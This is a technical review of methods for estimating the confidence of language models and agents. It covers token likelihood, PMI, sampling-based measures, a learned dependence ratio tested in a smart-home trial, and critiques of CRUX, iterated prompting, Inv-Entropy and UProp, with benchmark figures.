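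The method is black-box with respect to the agent, because the scorer needs only the text of the agent's proposals. The scorer does need an open model of its own, because it reads internal vectors from a copy of Mistral-7B. The agent in the trial is also an open model, which Tsai and colleagues fine-tuned. They write that a proprietary model could replace it, but they didn't test one, and a customer could fine-tune such a model only if its provider allowed it.

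"Single inference" means that the agent doesn't have to answer the same request many times to obtain a score, but planning still takes several passes. The agent selected four actions in the sample dialogue, so it needed at least four rounds of generating candidates, plus another to establish that nothing else passed the threshold. Every new candidate also has to go through a language model with 7 billion parameters before the recurrent unit can summarize it. This may well take less computation than generating many complete answers, since scoring a short text takes less than writing one, but the preprint reports no running times. The phrase also leaves out the work of annotating 20,000 requests and training the scorer, which a developer would have to repeat for a different set of tasks.

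The third term, "non-parametric", is the most confusing. In statistics, a non-parametric method usually lets the data determine the form of a distribution instead of assuming a formula with a fixed number of parameters. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* uses the word in this sense. Its method estimates how likely each label is for a new input with the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, which averages the labels of known examples and gives more weight to those closer to the input. The smart-home scorer, by contrast, has a fixed set of trained weights, which makes it parametric in the ordinary sense. The term fits the smart-home method only in that the method assumes no formula, such as a normal distribution, for how actions depend on requests.

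### Work since 2024

No known study has replicated the trial or applied the same estimator to another agent, although interest in the problem is growing. In the 120 papers that Lin and colleagues collected for their survey, work on uncertainty in agents is almost absent before 2024 and grows rapidly through 2025 and into 2026.

The closest later study also involves Apple, but with different researchers. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026) tested confidence scores on function calls, the structured commands that language models use to operate other software. To their knowledge, it is the first such evaluation. They tested token likelihood, repeated sampling and a prompt that asks the model whether its answer is true, but not the point-wise dependency, so there is still no direct comparison of the two approaches on the same actions.

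Ye and colleagues' design nevertheless shows how to fix several weaknesses of the smart-home trial. They tested eight models on tasks with known correct calls from the benchmark Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. They compared calls by their parsed structure, so a different order of arguments doesn't count as an error. For each model, they drew 1,000 random resamples to estimate the standard error of the AUROC. On four tasks combined, with 1,000 requests before exclusions, the standard error was typically about 0.025. A difference of 0.01 or 0.02 between methods would therefore be hard to detect for a single model.

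They also included 240 requests that the available function couldn't fulfil, where the right response was to make no call. Depending on the model, between 37 and 215 of these requests still produced a call. The smart-home data have no equivalent, because every request comes with suitable actions. If a user asked the home to renew a passport, for example, the agent should stop at once, but it is unknown whether the scorer would give every candidate a low ratio.

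Other researchers have focused on how uncertainty builds up over many steps. *From Sequence to Structure* (2026) represents an agent's run as a graph that links each step to the reasoning, tool results and feedback it depends on, and passes uncertainty along those links. It reports earlier detection of failures and better results than both conventional measures and recent ones designed for agents. The smart-home design instead joins all earlier actions into one string of text and scores each new action separately. That may be enough for a plan of three or four actions, where a user can see the whole list, but it doesn't estimate whether a longer task will succeed.

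## Comparison with token likelihood and repeated sampling

Tsai and colleagues proposed the learned ratio as an alternative to token likelihood and repeated sampling. Researchers have tested those two methods far more widely, mainly on questions with short answers.

### Token likelihood

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes a probability for every possible next token. The probability of a whole output of L tokens is the product

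p(a|x) = p(t₁|x) × p(t₂|x,t₁) × … × p(t_L|x,t₁,…,t_(L−1))

The sequence probability is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to each token of its output, and the negative log-likelihood is minus the logarithm of that product. With white-box access, both take almost no extra computation, since the model has already computed each token's probability.

An output's probability is the product of its token probabilities, none of which exceeds 1, so longer outputs tend to have lower probabilities. If every token has a probability of 0.9, an output of five tokens has a probability of 0.59 and an output of fifty has 0.005. Length normalization replaces the sum of the log-probabilities with their average, which corresponds to a probability of 0.9 per token for both outputs. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token. It is 1.11 for both outputs, and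 a lower value means more confidence.

Averaging token probabilities can hide a low probability on the token that determines the answer. *Unconditional Truthfulness* (Vazhentsev, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which Gemma 7B has to name the most widely spoken language that isn't an official language of the United States. The model starts its wrong answer with "Spanish", which has a low probability, but the later tokens have high probabilities because they follow naturally from the first. If the first of ten tokens has a probability of 0.2 and the other nine have 0.99, the sequence probability is 0.18, but the geometric mean per token is 0.84.

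Paraphrases cause a different problem, because a sequence probability applies to only one exact wording. When asked for the capital of Australia, a model might give a probability of 0.2 to each of three wordings of the answer Canberra, and 0.4 to a single wording of the answer Sydney. The most likely output is then "Sydney", although Canberra has the higher total probability, at 0.6.

### The model's own PMI

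Dividing by the base rate can undo this split. Suppose the answer Canberra has a probability of 0.6 with the question and 0.0006 over all prompts, and the three wordings are always equally common. Each wording then has a probability of 0.2 with the question and 0.0002 overall, so its ratio is 1,000, the same as for the answer as a whole. This works only if the choice of wording doesn't depend on the prompt. A request to answer in a full sentence, for example, would change the ratios.

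With white-box access, one can compute the PMI without an extra network by taking the output's log-probability given the prompt and subtracting its log-probability without the prompt. The PMI is the sum of this difference over all output tokens. A token that is predictable from the earlier output tokens alone, such as the second half of a name, contributes about zero.

Researchers first used this difference to choose outputs. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman and colleagues (2021) studied how wordings compete for probability in multiple-choice tests. They divided each answer's probability after the question by its probability after a short generic phrase suited to the task, which generally helped GPT-2 and GPT-3 models choose the right answer more often. In *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, Van der Poel, Cotterell and Meister (2022) applied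 PMI to summaries. They reasoned that an uncertain model falls back on text that is common in general, so when uncertainty about the next token was high, their method chose tokens by their PMI with the source document instead of by probability. This made invented content less likely without lowering the usual quality scores.

More recent work uses the difference to compare texts, as GEM does, or to compare models. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) computes it for many models on fixed sets of prompts and responses. Likelihood and dependence can move in opposite directions. After developers trained one Llama-based model further with direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of preferred and rejected responses, the average log-likelihood of the responses in one set fell by 24.0. Their average PMI rose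 by 2.4 because the log-likelihood without the prompt fell even more, by about 26.

An output's base rate is its average probability over a population of prompts, whereas its probability without a prompt is how likely the model is to begin a text with those words. For example, "Living room light: on" may be a common action in a smart home but a very unusual way to begin a document. Oyama and colleagues describe the empty prompt as a practical proxy and compare it with an average over shuffled prompts.

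Shuffled prompts are closer to the definition, but each one requires a scoring pass, and a sample can miss the prompts that make an answer likely. If only one prompt in 10,000 does so, a sample of 100 will probably contain none, and the estimated base rate will be too low and the PMI too high.

### Repeated sampling

Predictive entropy measures how widely a model's outputs are spread for one prompt:

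H(x) = −Σ p(a|x) log p(a|x), summed over all outputs a

It is zero if the model always gives the same output. Nobody can list every possible output, so researchers usually estimate it from about ten samples.

Mutual information, which measures how strongly outputs depend on prompts, is the entropy of the base rates minus the average of H(x) over all prompts. A low H(x) therefore shows strong dependence only if outputs vary from prompt to prompt. A home assistant that turns on the lights whatever the user asks for has an entropy of zero for every request, so by this measure it is completely certain. But its ratio r is always 1, because the request doesn't affect the output.

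Suppose a model answers the question about Australia ten times. It gives "Canberra" six times, "The city of Canberra" three times and "Sydney" once. With these frequencies as probabilities, the entropy is

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.90 nats

Most of this entropy comes from the two wordings for Canberra. If they count as one answer, the split is nine to one and the entropy falls to 0.33 nats.

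Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) introduced this correction, called semantic entropy, in *Semantic Uncertainty*. They group answers with a natural language inference (NLI) model, a smaller network trained to predict whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. Two answers go in the same group if each entails the other. The original version weights the groups by sequence probability, but group frequencies can be used instead when only the text is available.

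Semantic entropy still gives "Canberra" and "Sydney" the same score, because it scores the prompt rather than each answer. It also treats two answers as either the same or different. *Generating with Confidence* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2023) instead builds a graph that links the sampled answers by their similarity, from 0 to 1. An answer's average similarity to all ten answers measures confidence in that answer. If the two wordings for Canberra have a similarity of 1 to each other and 0 to "Sydney", Canberra scores 0.9 and Sydney scores 0.1.

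Their measure Deg scores the whole prompt as one minus the average similarity over all pairs of answers, which is 1 − 82/100 = 0.18 in the example. Another measure, EigV, counts distinct meanings using the eigenvalues of a matrix derived from the graph. It equals 2 in the example and takes fractional values when answers are partly similar. Both measures need only text.

In 2024, Qiu and Miikkulainen, in *Semantic Density*, combined similarity with the model's probabilities. The semantic density of an answer a is

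SD(a) = Σ pᵢKᵢ / Σ pᵢ, summed over the distinct sampled answers

where pᵢ is the model's probability for sampled answer i. K is the NLI model's probability that the two answers mean the same, plus half its probability that they are unrelated. It is therefore 1 for the same meaning, ½ for unrelated answers and 0 for a contradiction. If the three outputs in the example have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the density is 0.9 for Canberra and 0.1 for Sydney.

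Each distinct wording needs to be sampled only once, because the method weights it by its probability. In tests, four samples were usually nearly as good as ten. In practice, the probabilities are length-normalized, and obtaining them requires white-box access to the model.

Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Probabilities Are All You Need*, went back to probabilities without meanings. Their score, PRO, uses the K most likely outputs, with probabilities p₁ down to p_K:

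PRO = −log p_K − Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/p_K), summed from i = 1 to K

This score is a lower bound on the predictive entropy. Each omitted output has a probability of at most p_K, so the bound replaces the logarithm of that probability with log p_K. With K = 1, the score is the negative log-likelihood of the most likely output. A probability threshold determines K for each prompt.

The bound requires different outputs, but one of the paper's worked examples contains repeats. For a question about the sixth American president, it uses "John Quincy Adams" three times, with a probability of 0.455 each time, and "John Adams" once, with a probability of 0.159. These add up to 1.52, but the probabilities of different outputs cannot total more than 1. The published score is 0.404, whereas counting each answer once gives 1.36. Repetition therefore lowered the uncertainty score, so PRO partly measures agreement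 among samples in this example.

### How the measures differ from the learned ratio

| | Token likelihood | Model's own PMI | Repeated sampling | Learned ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Probability of one exact wording | Log of how much the prompt raises that probability | Spread or agreement of answers to one prompt | p(a\|x)/p(a) in the training pairs |
| Access to the model | Token probabilities | Token probabilities | Text; some versions also need probabilities | Text |
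| Labelled data | None | None | None, but often an NLI model | Example pairs of prompts and suitable actions |
| Calls per output | None beyond generating it | One extra scoring pass | Often ten generations, plus comparisons | One pass through the scorer |
| Common outputs | Can score high | Limited by the base rate | Can score high | Limited by the base rate |
| Rare outputs | Score high only if the prompt makes them likely | Can score very high; sensitive to errors in p(a) | May be missing from the sample | Can score very high; sensitive to errors in p(a) |
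| Same wrong answer every time | High confidence | Usually high | High confidence | High if trained on the model's outputs; can be low if trained on human choices |

The last row shows the most important difference. Unlike more samples, human choices can expose a mistake that the model repeats every time, such as the agent's confusion of heating with cooling.

### Recent benchmarks

*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 measures on four small models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 families. It also tested seven text-only measures on the much larger DeepSeek-V3. The tasks were trivia questions (TriviaQA), school mathematics (GSM8K) and programming (HumanEval). When the models answered without reasoning first, Deg and EigV had the best average rank over the four small models and seven evaluation metrics, followed by sequence probability.

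The result reverses between models, which that average does not show. The table gives AUROC and ECE on TriviaQA. P(True) is the probability a model gives to "true" when asked whether its answer is correct.

| Measure | Qwen3-4B AUROC | Qwen3-4B ECE | Llama-3.2-3B AUROC | Llama-3.2-3B ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.85 | 0.22 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Perplexity | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
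| P(True) | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.31 |
| Semantic density | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| Deg | 0.76 | 0.38 | 0.84 | 0.19 |

The published margins of error for AUROC are below 0.01, so the reversal isn't noise. Token likelihood was clearly better than sampling for Qwen3-4B and clearly worse for Llama-3.2-3B. P(True) went from the best ranking to slightly worse than chance. None of the ECE values is low, but entropy and Deg aren't probabilities, so their ECE also depends on how one converts them to a scale from 0 to 1.

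On DeepSeek-V3, Deg had an AUROC of only 0.57 on TriviaQA and 0.41 on HumanEval. The TriviaQA result is probably weak because a stronger model repeats its answer whether it is right or wrong, so agreement between answers is a poor sign of correctness. On the same questions, a third graph measure, Ecc, had the lowest ECE (0.03) but an AUROC of 0.48, so anyone choosing a score by calibration alone would have picked one that can't separate right answers from wrong ones.

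Another reason for caution about the Ecc results is that Ou and colleagues may have read the measure the wrong way round. Its AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.26 for Llama-3.2-3B, and reversing the order of the scores would have given 0.74.

Two other studies compared several of the same measures on older open models. Qiu and Miikkulainen tested seven Llama and Mistral models on four question-answering datasets, making 28 model-dataset pairs. Nguyen and colleagues tested five Gemma, Llama 2 and Falcon models on three datasets, making 15 pairs. The table gives the average AUROC over the pairs in each study.

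| Measure | Qiu and Miikkulainen | Nguyen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| PRO | – | 0.739 |
| Sequence probability | – | 0.715 |
| Semantic density | 0.774 | 0.709 |
| Deg | 0.738 | 0.695 |
| Length-normalized likelihood | 0.695 | 0.646 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.622 | 0.618 |

Semantic density ranked best in 26 of the 28 combinations in the earlier study, but that study tested likelihood only in its length-normalized form. Nguyen and colleagues added the plain sequence probability, which did about as well as semantic density on average and required no sampling. Semantic density's apparent advantage may therefore come partly from the choice of baseline.

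PRO was best or tied for best in 11 of the 15 combinations, but its average lead over sequence probability was only 0.024. About two-thirds of that lead came from Llama 2 on two of the datasets, and with the Falcon models the two scores were nearly identical. Nguyen and colleagues also chose PRO's probability threshold separately for each model and dataset, using about 100 questions with known answers, an advantage that sequence probability didn't have.

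The low figures for semantic entropy may partly reflect the design of the tests. Both studies generated the answers for semantic entropy with diverse beam search, which favors outputs that differ from each other, but the method was originally meant for random samples. Qiu and Miikkulainen also scored several answers to each question, and semantic entropy gives them all the same score. In the Llama-3.2-3B results above, semantic entropy performed as well as semantic density.

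### Reasoning, length and grading

Letting a model reason before it answers can greatly change the results. On GSM8K, Qwen3-1.7B got about 2% of the problems right without reasoning, and Deg had an AUROC of 0.46. With reasoning, the model got about 70% right, and Deg had an AUROC of 0.88 and an ECE of 0.04. Sequence probability had an AUROC of 0.71 but an ECE of 0.69. Its confidence was almost zero even though most of the answers were correct, because it multiplies token probabilities over a long chain of reasoning.

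Ou and colleagues report that reasoning improved the ranking metrics of sampling-based measures by 16%, averaged over the small models and the three tasks, compared with 10% for measures that need a single answer. On HumanEval, the average over all measures got slightly worse with reasoning. Small differences on HumanEval mean little, though, because it has only 164 problems and the margins of error for AUROC are typically 0.04 to 0.05.

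The length of the final answer also matters. Vazhentsev and colleagues used the prediction rejection ratio, which is 0 when a measure is no better than random at picking out bad outputs and 1 when it is perfect. For one of their models, perplexity scored 0.53 on PubMedQA, which has long answers about medical research, while sequence probability did worse than random. On SciQ, which has short science answers, sequence probability scored 0.81 and perplexity did worse than random, so neither measure is a safe default for both kinds of task.

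These figures depend on who or what judges the answers. Vazhentsev and colleagues tested perplexity on MedQUAD, a set of medical questions with long answers. It scored 0.80 when they judged answers by ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference answer based on the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order. It scored 0.35 when they used AlignScore, a trained model that compares meanings.

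Qiu and Miikkulainen and Nguyen and colleagues normally count an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L score is above 0.3. When the reference is the single word "Canberra", an answer of n words that includes it once scores 2/(n + 1). "Not Canberra" therefore scores 0.67 and counts as correct, but a true answer of six or more words, such as "The capital of Australia is Canberra", scores at most 0.29 and counts as wrong. Sequence probability also tends to be lower for longer answers, so this grading can overstate how well it detects errors.

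Nguyen and colleagues varied the threshold for Gemma-7B on SciQ. At 0.1, semantic density had a higher AUROC than sequence probability, 0.741 against 0.726. At 0.5, sequence probability had the higher AUROC, 0.823 against 0.750. A stricter threshold rejects more long answers, which could explain part of the change. But the AUROC of length-normalized likelihood also rose, from 0.751 to 0.818, so length can't be the whole explanation. In Qiu and Miikkulainen's tests, by contrast, semantic density generally improved as the threshold rose, while most other measures got worse.

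### Where this leaves the learned ratio

None of these benchmarks includes a learned dependence ratio, and the smart-home trial didn't test any of the measures they cover. Ou and colleagues list the model's own PMI in their survey of methods but didn't test it. The closest comparison is between PromptNCE and GEM, where estimates from text alone did as well as a likelihood-based measure at reproducing human associations. That comparison didn't test correctness, so it doesn't show which measure would detect more errors.

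The AUROC of roughly 0.65 implied by the smart-home results isn't comparable with the figures above either, because it comes from a different task, graded by exact matching against incomplete lists of actions. The ranking of established measures can reverse when the model, answer length or grading method changes, so a result from one simulated home is weak evidence about where the learned ratio would rank elsewhere.

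The score's formula suggests where it would differ from token likelihood and repeated sampling. Suppose a model gives Sydney a probability of 0.5 as the capital of Australia, Canberra 0.4 and the small city of Wagga Wagga 0.01. If their base rates over all questions are 0.001, 0.0004 and 0.000002, the ratios are 500 for Sydney, 1,000 for Canberra and 5,000 for Wagga Wagga. Dividing by the base rate moves Canberra above the better-known Sydney, but it puts Wagga Wagga, a very unlikely answer, first. The smart-home agent is partly protected from this problem because the scorer only ranks actions that the agent has already proposed.

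Benchmarks that pool many questions would add another difficulty, because a common answer such as "yes" always has a low ratio, while the name of a small city can have a ratio in the thousands. The pooled AUROC would then depend partly on whether rare answers are right more often than common ones. A fair test would need the base rate alone and an estimate of p(a|x) as baselines, alongside sequence probability and Deg.

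For a proprietary model that returns only text, Deg is the most natural alternative to the learned ratio because it requires no training pairs. The ratio is most likely to outperform Deg when the model repeats the same mistakes and the ratio is learned from human choices. That advantage probably depends on the task. Many smart home requests resemble each other, so a scorer can learn from some requests which actions suit others. Trivia questions often concern unrelated facts, so pairs about other countries would do little to help a scorer learn that the capital of Australia is Canberra.

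## Experiments that measure dependence by sampling the model

The learned ratio requires example pairs of prompts and actions. Researchers can also measure dependence without such pairs by changing part of a language model's input and seeing how much its answers change. In some of these methods, strong dependence is taken as a sign of confidence, and in others as a sign of doubt.

### Dependence on a supplied passage

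Yuan, Zhang and Kao (2025), in *A Context-Aware Dual-Metric Framework for Confidence Estimation in Large Language Models*, count dependence as confidence. Their method, CRUX, scores answers to questions about a passage of text. The model answers each question ten times with the passage and ten times without it. CRUX groups each set of answers by meaning, as semantic entropy does, and takes the difference in entropy:

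ΔH = H(answers without the passage) − H(answers with the passage)

Ten sampled answers that all differ have an entropy of 2.30 nats. If nine of the ten agree when the prompt includes the passage, the entropy falls to 0.33 nats, so ΔH is about 2 nats.

Yuan and colleagues relate ΔH to the mutual information between passage and answer. The two are equal only when averaged over passages, and only if the distribution of answers without a passage is a mixture of the distributions with each passage. For a single passage, they can differ widely. If a model always answers "Pacific" without the passage and "Atlantic" with it, the answer depends entirely on the passage, but both entropies are zero, so ΔH is zero too.

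A ΔH near zero can also mean that the model already knows the answer or that it can't use the passage. A model that knows which ocean Southern California borders says "Pacific" with or without the passage. When asked for a major export of the Normans, a model gave "armor", "horses" and "knights", although the passage said "fighting horsemen". CRUX therefore adds a second measure, the average similarity among all twenty answers, and a small trained network combines it with ΔH into one score.

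*PlugMem* (2026), which describes a memory module for agents, explains why PMI alone isn't enough either. A memory can make the correct action slightly more likely, which gives a positive PMI, and still leave the agent undecided among many poor actions. A low entropy reduction would reveal this indecision, but the reduction would be high if the memory made the agent certain of a wrong action.

The table gives AUROC averaged over the five question-answering datasets in the CRUX study. Deg and Ecc are the graph measures that compare sampled answers.

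| Score | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy reduction alone | 0.861 | 0.770 |
| Ecc | 0.898 | 0.756 |
| Deg | 0.907 | 0.733 |
| CRUX | 0.922 | 0.803 |

CRUX scored highest in all ten combinations of model and dataset, though in two its lead was 0.003 or less. Entropy reduction alone beat the best existing measure in only two of the ten, so most of the advantage comes from adding the similarity measure and the trained network. The existing measures were not trained in this way.

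The tests also favour agreement among answers and reliance on the passage. Yuan and colleagues counted a question as correct if most of the model's answers matched the reference, so questions with widely scattered answers rarely counted as correct. They kept only questions that the passage answers explicitly, so relying on it was always the right strategy. A false passage could reduce entropy just as much, and even a true one doesn't guarantee a correct answer. In one published case, the passage led the model to answer "at the railroad tracks" nearly every time, but these answers counted as wrong because the reference was "in a train car at the railroad tracks".

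### Dependence on the model's own earlier answers

In *To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM* (2024), Abbasi Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues treated strong dependence on the prompt as a sign of doubt. They wanted to separate two reasons why a model's answers vary. A question may have several right answers (aleatoric uncertainty), or the model may not know the answer (epistemic uncertainty). The entropy of the model's answers can be the same in both cases.

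In iterated prompting, the experimenter asks the model a question, adds its answer to the prompt as "one answer" to the question, and asks again. If somebody who knows the UK well has to name a city there, hearing that another person said "London" shouldn't affect their choice. Correct answers to the same question should therefore be independent of each other. If the model's second answer depends on its first, its answers don't follow the true distribution.

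Let Q(y₁,y₂) be the joint distribution of the model's first two answers, with Q₁ and Q₂ the distributions of each answer alone. Let P be the true distribution of a single answer. Independence makes the true joint distribution P(y₁)P(y₂). The Kullback–Leibler divergence D, the average of log Q/P over the model's answers, measures how far the model is from the truth. It splits into three parts:

D(Q ‖ P×P) = I(Q) + D(Q₁ ‖ P) + D(Q₂ ‖ P) ≥ I(Q)

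I(Q) is the mutual information between the two answers. Divergences can't be negative, so I(Q) is a lower bound on the model's total error, and a high value is evidence of error. It can be computed without knowing P. The other two terms measure how wrong each answer is on its own. A model that always answers "Sydney" for the capital of Australia has an I(Q) of zero, and all of its error lies in those terms. A low I(Q) is therefore not evidence that the answers are correct.

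Suppose one model says "London" or "Manchester" with equal probability whatever came before, and another picks one of two instruments at random and then repeats its choice. Both have an entropy of 0.69 nats for the first answer. The mutual information between the first and second answers is zero for the cities and 0.69 nats for the instruments, so only the model naming instruments looks uncertain by this measure.

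Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues also tested what happens when a prompt repeats a wrong answer many times. For the capital of the UK, 100 repetitions of "Paris" lowered the probability of "London" from almost 1 to about 0.96, counting only those two answers. For the national instrument of Ireland, the correct answer, "the harp", started at 0.94 and "uilleann pipes" at 0.06, but repeating "uilleann pipes" soon reduced the probability of "the harp" to nearly zero. When a question had several right answers, repeating one left the others fairly likely.

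The test with London also shows the difference between a ratio and its average. The probability of "Paris" rose by a factor of about 300 million, from about 10⁻¹⁰ to 0.04. But the model would almost never give "Paris" as its first answer, so this pair adds almost nothing to the mutual information.

### Testing iterated prompting

The main experiments used Gemini 1.0 Pro and ten sampled pairs of answers for each question. The method weights each distinct pair by the probability the model assigns it, so it needs token probabilities as well as text. On TriviaQA and AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, the MI score beat the probability of the model's top answer but did about as well as semantic entropy. For most of these questions, there is only one right answer or the model strongly prefers one answer.

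Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues added more questions with several answers by generating prompts such as "Name a type of" followed by a category from WordNet, a database of word meanings. They kept the 842 prompts on which the model's entropy was above 0.7 and mixed them with equal numbers of questions from TriviaQA or AmbigQA. The MI score did better than semantic entropy on both mixtures. They also set thresholds for an error rate of 5% on the TriviaQA mixture and 15% on the AmbigQA mixture. With these thresholds, they rejected almost every high-entropy question when using semantic entropy, but accepted many of them with few mistakes when using the MI score.

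This supports the argument, but the mixtures were designed to bring out the difference. The model was nearly always right on the WordNet prompts, which were selected for high entropy, so an entropy threshold was certain to reject many correct answers. On ordinary trivia, measuring dependence gave no clear advantage.

The theory also applies only loosely to the experiments. One theorem bounds the true mutual information using a finite sample, but it requires a correction for answers missing from the sample. The experiments set this correction to zero, which is justified only if the sample contains essentially all the answers the model could give.

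*Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) adapts iterated prompting to computer programs and treats zero MI as a sign that the code is likely to be correct. This doesn't follow from the bound, though it may hold for the programs the paper tested. Cukier (2026), in *A Conditional Mutual Information Analysis of Response Variety in Language Models*, points out that MI can be zero for two opposite reasons. One is that the words vary independently, like those on either side of "looked" in "he looked up" and "they looked down". The other is that a word doesn't vary at all, like "diem" after "carpe". A model that can give many right answers is like the first case, and one that always says "Sydney" is like the second.

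### Dependence on the wording

Song, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Inv-Entropy*, change the question's wording instead. They argue that two questions with the same meaning have the same right answer, so any difference between the model's answers must come from the model. Like iterated prompting, this method can reveal errors but can't rule them out, because a model may give the same wrong answer to every paraphrase.

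In their main tests, GPT-3.5-Turbo answered each question and nine paraphrases of it, several times each. A smaller model measured the similarity between every two inputs and between every two outputs. The method then takes a random walk in two steps. It moves from an output to a similar output, and from the matching input to a similar input. Let pᵢ be the probability that a walk from output i ends at input i. The score is

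−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, summed over the ten inputs

Song and colleagues describe this as the entropy of the inputs given the outputs, a measure of how diverse the inputs are that fit an output. But a conditional entropy would include the probability of every input the walk could reach, and this formula includes only the matching one. The omission can reverse the direction of the score. Suppose each input has a similarity of 1 to itself and 0.5 to the others:

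| Outputs | pᵢ | Published score | Full conditional entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All have the same meaning | 0.10 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| No two are similar | 0.18 | 3.10 | 2.27 |

When every paraphrase gets a different answer, the published Inv-Entropy score rises, as an uncertainty score should. The full conditional entropy falls slightly, because each output then gives more information about which paraphrase produced it. So in this example, greater dependence on the wording produces a higher uncertainty score, despite how Inv-Entropy is described.

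Inv-Entropy's AUROC ranged from 0.695 to 0.788 on five datasets and was the highest on each. Its lead over measures from outside its framework was clearly larger than the margins of error only on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, where it scored 0.780 against 0.648. Song and colleagues also tested a version based on outputs given inputs. It averaged 0.699, compared with 0.741 for Inv-Entropy, but the two were almost equal on TriviaQA. The comparison supports the published formula but can't show that the formula works because of the diversity of inputs.

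### Doubt inherited from earlier steps

An agent's next action usually depends on what it has already done. Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, treat this dependence as doubt that one step inherits from another. They split the uncertainty about the action at step t into two parts:

H(aₜ|x) = H(aₜ | earlier actions, x) + mutual information with the earlier actions

The first part, intrinsic uncertainty, is how much the next action varies when the earlier actions are fixed. The second, extrinsic uncertainty, is how much knowing the earlier actions reduces uncertainty about the next one. Suppose an agent opens one of two folders with equal probability, and the folder determines which of two commands it runs next. The intrinsic uncertainty at step 2 is zero, and the extrinsic uncertainty is 0.69 nats.

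Duan and colleagues add up the intrinsic and extrinsic parts over all steps and call the result the uncertainty of the whole run. In the example, this gives 0.69 nats for the choice of folder and another 0.69 for the command that follows from it. But there are only two possible runs, both equally likely, so the entropy is 0.69 nats. By the chain rule of probability, the entropy of a run is the sum of the intrinsic parts alone. Adding the extrinsic parts counts an early choice again at each later step it affects. The total may be useful as a score, but it isn't the joint uncertainty over a full run, which *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026) sets as the goal for agents.

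UProp estimates the mutual information by sampling, because measuring it directly would require exploring every possible sequence of actions. At each step, it samples ten actions, picks one at random to continue with, and repeats until the agent finishes. It does this ten times for each task, so a task of five steps requires about 500 sampled actions.

The tests used AgentBench-OS, in which agents carry out tasks on a Linux computer, and StrategyQA, in which they search Wikipedia to answer yes-or-no questions. The table compares UProp's AUROC with that of predictive entropy averaged over steps, which was the best of seven existing measures on both benchmarks.

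| Model | AgentBench-OS: UProp | Predictive entropy | StrategyQA: UProp | Predictive entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 0.781 | 0.768 | 0.544 | 0.542 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.791 | 0.782 | 0.604 | 0.623 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.814 | 0.760 | 0.766 | 0.669 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.767 | 0.724 | 0.607 | 0.559 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.704 | 0.707 | 0.617 | 0.573 |
| Average | 0.771 | 0.748 | 0.628 | 0.593 |

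UProp scores lower than predictive entropy with Qwen2.5-72B on AgentBench-OS and with GPT-3.5-Turbo on StrategyQA. With GPT-4.1-Nano on StrategyQA, it also scores lower than a version of predictive entropy that combines the steps by root mean square (0.544 against 0.551). Gemma-2-27B accounts for about half of UProp's average gain on each benchmark. Duan and colleagues give no error bars. AgentBench-OS has only 144 test tasks, and most of the models completed about 30% of them, which implies a standard error of roughly 0.04 for each AUROC. Comparisons between the measures are somewhat more precise because all the measures used the same samples.

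### How the current action cancels

The formulas show that UProp doesn't measure dependence between steps. Let b be the preceding action the agent took, and let b₁ to b_N be the actions it sampled at that step. To measure how strongly the next action a depends on b, one has to compare its probability after b with its average probability after all the sampled actions:

p(a|x) ≈ (1/N) Σ p(a|bₙ,x)

UProp's equation 7 replaces every p(a|bₙ,x) with p(a|b,x) and weights it by cₙ, the closeness of bₙ to b as text:

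p̂(a|x) = Σ p(a|b,x) cₙ = p(a|b,x) × Σ cₙ

Equation 8 puts this estimate into the formula for PMI, where the probability of the current action appears above and below the line and cancels:

log [p(a|b,x) / p̂(a|x)] = −log Σ cₙ

UProp's extrinsic term then depends only on the closeness of the preceding samples. Suppose two agents are each equally likely to choose either of the same two folders. One agent then runs the same command whichever folder it chose, while the other runs a different command for each folder. The true mutual information between folder and command is zero for the first agent and 0.69 nats for the second, but UProp computes the same extrinsic term for both.

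Duan and colleagues justify the replacement by assuming that similar preceding actions lead to similar probabilities for the next action. This is plausible when the preceding actions are two spellings of the same command. But the assumption doesn't cover cases where different preceding actions lead to different next actions, which is when strong dependence arises.

### What could explain the gain

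UProp's results are still somewhat better than those of predictive entropy, so something in the score must help. One candidate is the way it adjusts for the length of a run. Let Uₜ be the intrinsic term at step t and Eₜ the extrinsic one. UProp divides the sum of both by Σ(1 + Eₜ/Uₜ). Since Uₜ + Eₜ equals Uₜ(1 + Eₜ/Uₜ), the score for a run is

Σ wₜUₜ / Σ wₜ, with wₜ = 1 + Eₜ/Uₜ

This is a weighted average of the intrinsic terms. The extrinsic terms affect only the weights, so they can't raise the score above the highest intrinsic uncertainty in the run, and they sometimes lower the score.

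The weights tend to favour later steps, because step t has t − 1 extrinsic terms, one for each earlier action. With the printed formula for closeness and ten samples, each term is at least 6.9 nats, even if all ten preceding samples are identical. Duan and colleagues write that the preceding action should add no uncertainty in this case. Their finding that extrinsic uncertainty dominates after the first few steps could therefore come largely from the growing number of terms.

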